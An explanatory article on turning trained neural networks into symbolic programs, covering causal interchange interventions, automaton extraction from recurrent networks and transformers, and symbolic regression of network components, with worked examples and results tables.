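# Turning trained neural networks into executable symbolic programs

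## What it means to turn a network into a program

A neural network is a function built from arithmetic on large tables of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time, until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. The finished network may add numbers or translate French very well, but its file contains only numbers, with no variable names, no loops, and no line of code that carries a digit. An ordinary program for the same job would have all of these, and a programmer could read it, change one line, or sometimes prove it correct.

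Extraction means automatically producing a symbolic program from a trained network. A symbolic program is built from discrete, named operations ("and", "add", "move to state 2") that a person can follow and a computer can run. Researchers have attempted this since the 1980s. Most train a network and then search for a logical rule that approximates its outputs, as Leandro (2026) observes in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*. Whether that approximation is good enough depends on what the program is for.

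### Three kinds of network

In a feed-forward network, information passes only from input to output. The input is a list of numbers, or vector, x. A layer computes h = g(Wx), where W is a matrix of weights and g is a fixed nonlinear function applied to every entry of Wx, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the output of one unit, or neuron. The next layer takes h as its input. Without g, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

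This form barely limits what the network can compute. According to the universal approximation theorem, which the university lecture *Neural Networks* (2026) sets out, a single hidden layer with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. The theorem doesn't cover what training will find. So we can learn almost nothing about the algorithm from the wiring diagram alone, and we have to look at the weights or the network's behaviour.

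A recurrent network takes in a sequence one symbol at a time. From each symbol to the next it carries a vector, the hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the update for the simplest version:

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ),  yₜ = f(V hₜ)

Here xₜ is the current symbol, hₜ is the new hidden state, yₜ is the output, and f turns the last set of numbers into an answer. The matrices U, W and V stay the same at every step, and only h changes. Therefore h must hold everything the network retains about the earlier part of the sequence, so anyone trying to extract a program has only one place to look.

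The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no such single place. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each position. In a draft chapter on transformers, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe this vector as the residual stream, which each component reads from and adds its output to. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, while attention heads carry information between positions.

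An attention head at position i multiplies the vector there by a weight matrix to get a query, qᵢ. It multiplies the vector at each position j up to and including i by two other matrices to get a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. It then scores the match between the query and each key as qᵢ·kⱼ/√dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in the key vector. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses a last matrix to bring the sum to the right size for the stream. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a head at the word "it" might put most of its weight on "chicken". The original transformer of 2017 had eight such heads in each layer and a stream of 512 numbers per position, and a modern one may have 96 layers or more. All the heads add their outputs to the same stream,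 so the pieces of a computation are mixed together.

### Automata, formulas and programs

An extracted program can take several forms, and computing parity is a small task that illustrates them. The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads symbols. Parity needs two states:

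| Current state | Next state on reading 0 | Next state on reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd |
| odd | odd | even |

The machine starts in the state "even", and reading the string 1011 takes it to odd, odd, even and odd, so the answer is 1. The table has four entries and handles strings of any length. Someone who extracts an automaton from a recurrent network hopes that the network's hidden states, which are vectors of real numbers, fall into a few groups that behave like the states in such a table. This cannot work for some tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance at every depth of nesting, because a finite automaton would need a separate state for each depth.

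A formula gives the output directly in terms of the inputs. For two bits, parity is the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. In ordinary arithmetic, this is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Symbolic regression is the search for a short formula that fits a set of input-output pairs.

Occasionally no search is needed. Leandro works with networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons clip their output to the range from 0 to 1. A neuron that adds two inputs and subtracts 1 then computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is "and" when the inputs are bits. Without the subtraction, it computes min(1, x + y), which is "or". One can therefore read a logical formula off such a network neuron by neuron. On MONK-3, a small artificial classification problem, Leandro obtained a formula that negates the "or" of two input features and classifies 97.2% of cases correctly. Ordinary training does not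 produce weights like these, so a formula for an ordinary network normally has to come from a search.

A program in a general language can use variables, loops and branches:

```python
def parity(bits):
    state = 0
    for b in bits:
        state = state ^ b   # ^ is XOR
    return state
```

This is the two-state automaton again, with 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd", so the three forms overlap considerably. But the choice of language matters because it determines which computations have short descriptions. Some methods produce Python programs, as MIPS does for recurrent networks. Others use RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.

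### Same outputs, different steps

An extracted program can give the same answers as a network without computing them in the same way. For example, two programs can compute the parity of three bits by grouping the operations differently. The left-grouped program computes (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR x₃, and the right-grouped program computes x₁ XOR (x₂ XOR x₃). The programs agree on all eight possible inputs, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

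However, each program computes an intermediate value, the result in the brackets, which we can change. We run each program on a source input, 100, and record its intermediate value. Then we run it on a base input, 000, overwrite the intermediate value with the recorded one, and let the program finish.

| | Left-grouped | Right-grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value on source 100 | 1 XOR 0 = 1 | 0 XOR 0 = 0 |
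| Remaining step on base 000, after the copy | 1 XOR 0 | 0 XOR 0 |
| Output | 1 | 0 |

Now the outputs differ. Copying an internal value from one run into another and observing the output is called an interchange intervention. The terms "base" and "source" follow *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which defines the operation in general. There are 64 ways to choose a base and a source among the eight inputs, and the pair 000 and 100 is one of 32 for which the two programs give different outputs.

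A program and a network have a **behavioural match** if they give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs. They have a **mechanistic match** if the program's intermediate steps also correspond to intermediate states of the network, and changing a step has the same effects as changing the corresponding state. A behavioural match may not extend beyond the stated inputs. Three-bit parity can be tested on every possible input, but a program for strings of any length can agree with a network on every string up to length ten and disagree at length eleven.

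A network's behaviour also never determines a unique program. A lookup table with eight rows computes three-bit parity too, without any intermediate values, and adding useless steps to any program produces a different program with the same behaviour.

For some purposes, it hardly matters whether the program retraces the original network's steps. *Bern2Edge* (El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts networks into rules so that they run efficiently on small chips. The rules cut the use of one scarce kind of arithmetic unit by up to 89% and lower accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. An engineer who wants that saving can use the rules either way. Retracing the steps matters far more to someone who wants to know why the network gave an answer, or what it will do on untested inputs.

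### Running the test on a real network

A network has no labelled variable to overwrite, so the experimenter must first guess where the intermediate value is stored. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The experimenter hypothesizes that the network computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, copying the program's intermediate sum from source to base changes the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then copies the vector at L from the network's source run into its base run and checks whether the network also outputs 12. If the program and network agree for every pair of inputs, L has the same causal role in the network as x + y has in the program.

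Simply finding x + y at L would be weaker evidence. Researchers can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a quantity from a network's internal vectors. But Geiger and colleagues use a constructed network to show that a probe can find information that plays no part in producing the output. The intervention reveals this mistake because copying an unused value does not change the output.

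The location can be part of a vector. In *PLOT* (2026), a swap replaces chosen coordinates or directions and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of base-source pairs on which the program and network give the same output after the swap. If a network computed three-bit parity in the left-grouped way, testing the right-grouped hypothesis at the location of x₁ XOR x₂ would give a score of 50%, the same as chance.

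Results from real networks are seldom this clean. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer transformer, to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, without error. They then tested which pair it adds first. The three numbers were still separate up to layer 4, and only the complete sum remained by layer 11. In between, "X + Y first" fitted better than the other two orders. This is likely because each position in this transformer can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so X is available when the network processes Y, but Z is not. Even this order fitted only partly. The network did not move cleanly from one stage to the next across layers, and different inputs seemed to be at different stages in the same layer.

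Pîslar and colleagues worry that a program that passes, say, 70% of the swaps could be either mostly right or thoroughly misleading. They therefore assign different inputs to different programs. On a second task, in logic, single programs accounted for no more than about half of the 64 inputs when a perfect score was required, while one combination accounted for 88%. Some of that gain probably reflects selection, since the procedure chooses each program's inputs after seeing which swaps succeed.

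A perfect score can also be uninformative. The hypothesis that GPT-2 small holds the whole sum X + Y + Z as its intermediate value passed every swap at every layer, because the chosen part of the stream carried everything the output depends on. This result doesn't show the order of the additions. A mechanistic match is informative only if the program has steps that the test could have shown to be wrong.

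### Pedagogical and decompositional extraction

Researchers who extracted if-then rules from networks in the 1990s made a related distinction. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed the techniques of the time and proposed a taxonomy with five criteria. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists these as the language of the rules, their quality, how much computation the technique needs, how well it carries over to other architectures, and its "translucency", meaning how much of the network's interior it uses.

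**Pedagogical** methods, at one end of the translucency scale, treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its answers. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the idea to Craven and Shavlik in 1994 and the name to the 1995 survey. **Decompositional** methods, at the other end, extract rules for the individual units inside the network. El-Din and colleagues still use both terms. They cite TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying the network, as pedagogical, and DeepRED, which derives rules layer by layer, as decompositional.

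"Pedagogical" and "decompositional" describe what a method analyses, while "behavioural" and "mechanistic" describe how the finished program matches the network. A decompositional method can therefore produce a program that matches the network only in behaviour. DeepRED, for example, extracts rules layer by layer, but its final step merges them into one set that maps inputs directly to outputs, leaving no intermediate steps to compare with the network's. The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) uses the category "eclectic" for methods that analyse the interior but deliver only input-output rules. It also notes that decompositional methods assume units have discrete values after training. If a unit carries information in its intermediate values, rules that treat it as on or off will misdescribe it.

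Conversely, a two-state parity automaton learned only from a recurrent network's answers might still describe the network's hidden state correctly. To find out, someone would have to copy hidden states from one run to another and see whether the answers change as the automaton predicts.

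## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network and a finite automaton both compute their next state from only the current state and the next input symbol. Researchers noticed the resemblance around 1990, and Giles and colleagues soon proposed grouping a network's hidden states to recover an automaton, as *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) recounts.

Most of this work uses acceptors, networks that read a string and accept or reject it. The accepted strings form the network's language, which is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. Parity is regular, unlike the language of balanced brackets with unlimited depth.

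### Dividing up the hidden states

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used small networks whose neurons output values between 0 and 1. They trained one with four neurons to accept only strings without three 0s in a row, then plotted its hidden states on test strings. The points fell into clumps. Omlin and Giles hypothesized that groups of clumps were the states of an automaton the network had learned, and they extracted it as follows:

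1. Divide the range of each of the N neurons into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into q^N cells.
2. Starting from the initial hidden state, feed in every symbol, then every symbol after that, and so on. When the network enters a new cell, create an automaton state for it and continue from the vector that got there first. When it enters a cell already visited, record the transition and go no further along that path.
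3. Mark a state as accepting if the network's output neuron is above 0.5 there.
4. When no new cells turn up, merge all states that no future input could tell apart. A standard algorithm does this and yields the unique smallest automaton for the language.

Suppose a network with two neurons has learned parity, and q is 2, so each neuron counts as low or high. The search might find three of the four cells:

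| Cell | Next cell on reading 0 | Next cell on reading 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low (start) | low, low | high, low | no |
| high, low | high, high | low, low | yes |
| high, high | high, high | low, low | yes |

The last two rows have the same accept/reject label and lead to the same cells, so the final step merges them, leaving the two-state parity automaton.

The weak point is the second step, where one vector represents every vector in its cell. If some of the others behave differently, the automaton will be wrong. A larger q makes this less likely but creates many more cells. Omlin and Giles looked for the smallest q whose automaton classified all the training strings correctly. Different values of q could give different automata from the same network, and several of these could be consistent with the training strings.

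The networks became less reliable on long strings. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks, each with eight neurons, on 1,000 strings from a language with a ten-state automaton. The average error was 0.84% on strings of up to 15 symbols and about 4.6% on strings of 100 or 1,000 symbols. They attributed the difference to the networks' internal representation becoming unstable as strings get longer.

### Kolen's objection

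In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that this kind of instability could make the extracted automaton an illusion. Automata theory treats two states as the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs, whereas clustering groups hidden states by how close together they are.

Kolen's example is a network with three state units that outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. Points that start in the same cell, however small, will eventually give different outputs after the same inputs. An extraction method would then have to record two possible next states for one symbol, although the network is deterministic.

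His second argument concerns a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. At any given speed this yields runs of r's followed by runs of l's, with the two counts differing by at most one. The runs from wheels of many speeds form a language that no finite automaton accepts, because the number of l's depends on the number of r's, which has no limit. A context-free grammar, the kind that describes nested brackets, can generate it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language requires a more powerful kind of grammar. The wheels are the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions.

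The wheel argument seems weaker against acceptors. Training fixes which outputs mean yes and which mean no, and two hidden states are then equivalent if they lead to the same outputs on all future inputs. The observer's cells are only an attempt to group equivalent states together. The argument from diverging points is harder to answer, because it implies that for some networks no set of cells, however small, can do this correctly.

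### Casey's theorem

Whether extraction fails depends on the network. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain that Casey assumed a noisy environment, where the noise could be the rounding error of a digital computer.

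Noise can move a hidden state to any nearby point. For the network to stay correct, all those points must behave alike, so each automaton state needs a region of some size. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of an online text on recurrent networks, states the result in terms of regions that are closed, have nonempty interiors and do not overlap. Reading a symbol must take every point of one region into the region for the correct next state. Points in the same region can still move apart, but they cannot end up in different regions as Kolen's did.

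Tiňo and colleagues add that a finite number of equal cubes is always enough to separate the regions, so the clustering method will find the right automaton for a robust network if the cells are fine enough. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) also repaired the proof of a related result, that networks with noisy states can perform only finite-state computations.

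The theorem does not tell us whether a particular trained network is robust. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised an empirical check. They trained networks with two hidden units on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages over 0 and 1, and extracted automata on a 200 × 200 grid and again on a 500 × 500 grid. If a network is really computing with finitely many states, the size of the automaton should settle as the grid gets finer. These are the sizes once each network had learned its training strings:

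| Tomita language | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest automaton found by Tomita |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

This test found no finite set of states in five of the seven networks, although all five had fitted their data. With more training, networks 4 and 6 settled at four and three states respectively, but networks 2, 3 and 7 had still not settled after 10,000 passes through the data. Network 4 settled in a single pass, which moved its weights by a distance of only 0.004. Before that pass, the 500 × 500 grid gave an automaton of up to 2,564 states, and after it the analysis stopped at four. Tomita's training sets were very small, and Blair and Pollack suggest that fuller ones might have kept the networks regular.

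The hidden states of Network 5 showed no obvious clusters, yet the finer grid produced a seven-state automaton. Extraction therefore does not require visible clusters.

An interchange intervention on the whole hidden state is equivalent to testing the network on one more string. Suppose a network has read the string u, and we copy its hidden state into a run that has read v. If both runs then read s, the altered run must give the network's ordinary answer to u followed by s, because the hidden state is all the network retains of what it has read. An automaton that agrees with the network on every string therefore passes all such tests, even if someone learned it from the network's answers alone, though nobody can confirm that agreement by checking every string. The tests also don't show how the network calculates a single step, or whether different parts of the hidden state hold different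 variables.

Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who uses the network only to obtain an automaton and then discards it. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* takes this approach to transducers, automata that output a string as they read one. The method changes the network's architecture and training to make the transducer easier to extract.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

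Grids don't scale to large networks, because 50 neurons with only two intervals each already produce 2⁵⁰ cells, about a million billion. The other main approach starts from strings, and the size of the hidden state hardly affects it.

One extraction method relies on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. L* avoids this problem by choosing its own strings. It assumes a "teacher", a procedure that answers two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string the automaton misclassifies.

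L* stores the answers in an observation table. Each row represents the beginning of a string, and each column an ending. The entry is 1 if the beginning followed by the ending is in the language, and 0 otherwise. Some rows represent states, and the rest extend those rows by one symbol. The table is **closed** if every extension has the same entries as some state row. It is **consistent** if any two state rows with the same entries still match after both are extended by the same symbol. L* can build an automaton from a table that is closed and consistent.

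Suppose the target language is the set of binary strings that contain 11. L* starts with a table whose only state row and column are labelled with the empty string. The empty string, 0 and 1 are all outside the language, so every entry is 0 and the table is closed. L* proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything, and the teacher returns the counterexample 11.

The automaton treats 1 and the empty string as the same state. But adding 1 to the first gives 11, which is in the language, and adding 1 to the second gives 1, which is not. L* therefore adds the ending 1 as a column. The row for 1 now has the entries 0 and 1, which match no state row, so it becomes a state and L* adds its extensions, 10 and 11. The row for 11 is new as well, and it also becomes a state. Then the table is closed:

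| Beginning | Ending: empty | Ending: 1 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | state A (start) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | state B |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | state C (accepting) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A on reading 0 → A |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | B on reading 0 → A |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | C on reading 0 → C |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | C on reading 1 → C |

The rows for 1 and 11 also supply the two missing transitions on reading 1, from A to B and from B to C. This automaton is correct, and L* needed only eleven different strings to fill the table.

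If two rows differ, some ending gives different answers when added to the two beginnings, so no correct automaton can put those beginnings in the same state. L* therefore never proposes an automaton with more states than the language requires, and its running time is polynomial in the number of those states.

### The network as teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher. Running the network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder because equivalence is undecidable for recurrent networks in general, so Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer with a second automaton, built from a coarse division of the hidden states.

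The division starts with one cell. The method explores the resulting coarse automaton alongside the one L* has proposed, feeding both the same symbols and recording which cells correspond to which L* states. Two problems can arise during this exploration.

If the search reaches a string for which the network and the proposed automaton give different outputs, that string is a real counterexample, and L* receives it.

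A single cell may also correspond to two different L* states, reached by strings w₁ and w₂. Since L* proposes only minimal automata, some ending s is accepted from one of these states and rejected from the other. The method runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. If the network and the L* automaton classify either string differently, that string is the counterexample. If they agree on both, the network's hidden states after w₁ and w₂ lead to different outputs, so the cell is too coarse. The method then splits the cell in two with a support vector machine, a classifier that here draws a curved boundary with a wide margin between the two hidden states. It then restarts the comparison.

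In the example above, the empty string and 1 begin in the same cell, but L* assigns them to different states, A and B. Appending 1 separates A from B. If the network accepts 11 and rejects 1, the method splits the cell. If the network wrongly rejects 11, the method returns 11 to L* as a counterexample, and extraction continues with the language the network actually learned.

Each split thus responds to strings that the network distinguishes, and it normally adds one cell. The first split adds more, because a single cell is so coarse that the comparison could end too early. It cuts along the ten or so dimensions where the conflicting hidden states differ most. The user also supplies one accepted and one rejected string. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out, and either way it returns the last automaton from L*. Agreement between the automata does not prove that they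 match the network, since both may be wrong in the same place.

### What the extractions found

Weiss and colleagues tested only networks that had reached 100% accuracy on their training strings and at least 99.9% on a separate set. They used GRUs and LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network with extra components for retaining information. The method recovered the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita languages, taking under two seconds for each.

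They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated regular languages with five or ten states. For 36 of them, extraction produced exactly the target automaton within 30 seconds. Many of the other results were close. For GRUs trained on ten-state languages, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of strings on average, even at length 1,000. In the one clear failure, the method accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

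Weiss and colleagues also tried Omlin and Giles's method, with two intervals per neuron, on the networks for ten-state languages. It did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. On strings of length 1,000, these automata almost always ran into a missing transition. When they did give an answer, their accuracy was often above 99%. Weiss and colleagues point out that this may mean little, because with so many cells, each hidden state could have had its own cell.

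Balanced parentheses, which are not a regular language, are a harder test. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,600 strings each, made of letters and parentheses nested up to 11 deep. They then ran L* for 400 seconds with two ways of answering equivalence queries, their own and plain random sampling:

| Network | Equivalence queries answered by | Agreement with network on training strings | Deepest nesting handled |
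|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | dividing hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | dividing hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

Each automaton handled nesting up to a certain depth, and each new counterexample raised that depth by one. Random sampling seldom finds the next counterexample because random strings rarely contain deep, well-formed nesting. K-means clustering, which sorts points into a preset number of groups, did even worse. With up to 100 groups, it never learned balanced parentheses correctly to any depth.

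Near the end of the GRU run, the method returned a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted. Such errors were common. An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses scored perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

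Another LSTM learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test scores. L* proposed the correct automaton for this language after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search rejected that automaton because the network wrongly accepted "aca11". By the time limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states because what the network had learned was more complex than the task. This larger automaton matched all the network's classifications on the training strings and more than 99.9% on random strings of every length tested.

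The test sets missed these errors because their strings came from the same source as the training strings. L* chooses strings that would separate two states, however unusual those strings are.

The method is limited because L* does not tolerate noise, so every odd answer from the network may require new states. For the email network, the last automaton had 134 states and was about as accurate as random guessing on the training strings. A very large automaton is too complex for a person to read, though it is evidence that the network did not learn a simple rule.

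Other researchers have returned to the hidden states and looked for better ways to group them. State merging starts with a separate state for every prefix of the sample strings, then merges states that seem equivalent. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used such a method to recover faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, and more sample strings improved the results. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simple version to study a network that reports parity after every symbol. If two strings lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network will produce the same outputs for any continuation, so a few such matches can reduce an infinite tree of states to a finite automaton. MIPS, in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), uses an integer autoencoder to represent clustered hidden states as integers.

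### Networks that output probabilities

Many networks don't answer yes or no. A language model gives a probability for every possible next symbol, and a weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers, suits it better. In the general form there is a row vector α, a column vector β, and a matrix A for each symbol. The weight of a string is

f(x₁x₂…xₖ) = α A(x₁) A(x₂) … A(xₖ) β

For example, let α be (1, 0), let β be the column (0, 1), and let A(0) be the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Let A(1) have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). After a string with three 1s, the row vector is (1, 3) and the weight is 3. With only two states, this machine counts 1s without limit, which no ordinary finite automaton can do. But its current condition is again a vector of real numbers, so it is less readable than an ordinary finite automaton.

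A deterministic weighted automaton keeps more of the network's behavior. It is in exactly one state at a time, and each state has a probability for every next symbol and for the end of the string. If the start state gives the symbol 1 a probability of 0.3, and the state it leads to ends the string with probability 0.4, then the string 1 has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extended learning from queries and counterexamples to these automata in 2019. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) cites their work as a precedent. The observation table must hold probabilities, and a trained network almost never produces the same probability twice, so the learner has to treat two rows as equal when they differ by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, an entry of 0.50 matches 0.54, and 0.54 matches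 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58. The three rows have no natural division into states, so the result depends on the tolerance and on which rows the learner compares first. Kolen's complaint about the observer's choices therefore applies more strongly here than to acceptors.

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that there are also clustering methods for probabilistic automata. Their own method extracts lattice automata, which can handle an infinite alphabet. L* can't handle inputs that are vectors of real numbers, because it needs a row for each symbol that can follow a state.

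### Automata from transformers

A transformer does not carry a hidden state from one symbol to the next, so it is less obvious what to divide into cells. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) first approximates the transformer with a continuous-state machine, then applies L*. Adriaensen and Maene object that this machine is a separately trained recurrent network, so the cells belong to that network rather than to the transformer.

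Adriaensen and Maene instead use the transformer's vector at the current position, just before the transformer converts it into an output. They extract Moore machines, which are finite automata with an output label on each state. The transformer computes the vector from the entire string so far, not from the previous state. The automaton's states may therefore correspond to something in the transformer, but its transitions do not.

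They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols from seven regular languages and tested them on strings of 100. The method recovered the target machine for five of the languages in all three runs, usually in about a fifth of a second. It recovered the machine for a sixth language, strings that begin with 1, in two of three runs.

The seventh language, parity, is known to be hard for transformers to learn. The transformers trained on it made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. The method still returned the correct two-state parity machine in two of three runs, because the search compared the machines with the transformers only on short strings, where the transformers did compute parity. Over the last ten positions of the test strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time, which is about chance. Adriaensen and Maene conclude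 that their method is faithful when the transformer has learned the language, but someone who saw only the extracted machine could not tell that the transformer had not learned parity.

The method was more informative about transformers trained only on strings that belong to the language. On the language of strings made entirely of 1s, these transformers scored zero over the last ten positions of the test strings. The extracted machines agreed with them perfectly and lacked the "garbage state" that an automaton enters once a string can no longer be accepted, which explains the score. Such training data never includes strings that reach this state.

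da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars for nested brackets, which go beyond finite automata. They encode a string as a tree in which each opening bracket has its contents on one branch and its closing bracket on the other, and then run a version of L* on trees. Their method needs only the network's yes-or-no answers. For the i-th equivalence query, it draws

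n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random trees and looks for a disagreement. This keeps the probability of accepting an automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such trees below δ. With both set to 0.05, the first query takes 74 trees.

VPL*, an earlier method for recurrent networks, recorded a "no" for every tree that did not encode a well-formed string, without running the network on it. Da Silva and Yovine used that rule to extract a grammar from a transformer trained on balanced brackets, and after 136 membership queries they had the correct two-rule grammar. They then changed the rule so that the learner ran the transformer on ill-formed strings as well. The transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of the 12,001 queries about ill-formed strings. Some of the accepted strings had too many opening brackets and others had too many closing ones. The learner chose its queries based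 on earlier answers, so that share is not an error rate. As a check, they ran the same procedure on 15 true grammars of this type, and none of the 24,228 queries about ill-formed strings led to an acceptance.

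## Fitting formulas to the parts of a trained network

Automata suit networks that read symbols, but many networks turn numbers into numbers, such as the positions of planets into their accelerations, and formulas describe these functions better. Researchers run the trained network on many inputs, record the inputs and outputs of one component, and use symbolic regression to search for a formula that fits them.

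### How the search works

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as y = ax + b, and finds the constants. Symbolic regression must find the form as well. The review *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) describes this as a search over a large space of operations combined with a search for the right constants. Cranmer (2023) notes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* that the problem is NP-hard even with few variables. Practical tools therefore rely on searches that may miss the best formula.

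Most tools store a formula as a tree. For example, the force between two electric charges is proportional to (q₁ × q₂) / (r × r). The division is at the top of the tree, the two multiplications are below it, and the leaves are q₁, q₂, r and r. This tree has seven nodes. PySR, Cranmer's open-source tool, measures a formula's length by its number of nodes by default.

PySR's method is modelled on evolution. It creates several populations of short random formulas and then repeats these steps:

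1. Draw a few formulas at random from one population and compare their fitness, which depends on error and length. The fittest usually wins.
2. Copy the winner and alter the copy. A mutation changes, adds or removes a node, for example turning q₁ × q₂ into q₁ + q₂. A crossover swaps a branch of the tree with a branch from another formula.
3. Put the new formula in the place of the oldest one. Removing the oldest, and not the worst, keeps the population from settling too early on one kind of formula.
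4. After many such rounds, simplify all the formulas algebraically and adjust their constants with a standard numerical optimizer.
5. Move some formulas between populations.

The simplification has to wait because mutations sometimes turn useless formulas into useful ones. For example, x·x − x·x equals 0, but one more mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y. The optimizer matters because random mutations would almost never produce a constant like 15.5.

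The search returns the best formula it has found at each length, which gives a trade-off curve between error and length. The table below shows part of such a curve from Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used an older search tool called Eureqa. The data came from one component of a network trained on particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles, r is the straight-line distance, and m₂ is the mass of the second particle.

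| Length | Formula | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8.71Δx/r | 68.3 | 0.23 |
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.2 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

A formula's score is the drop in the logarithm of the error from the next shorter formula on the list, divided by the number of nodes added. The method selects the formula with the highest score, here the one of length 16. This formula has the right form for the force, since a force of magnitude 1/r has a horizontal component proportional to Δx/r². Longer formulas only add small corrections that reduce the error a little more.

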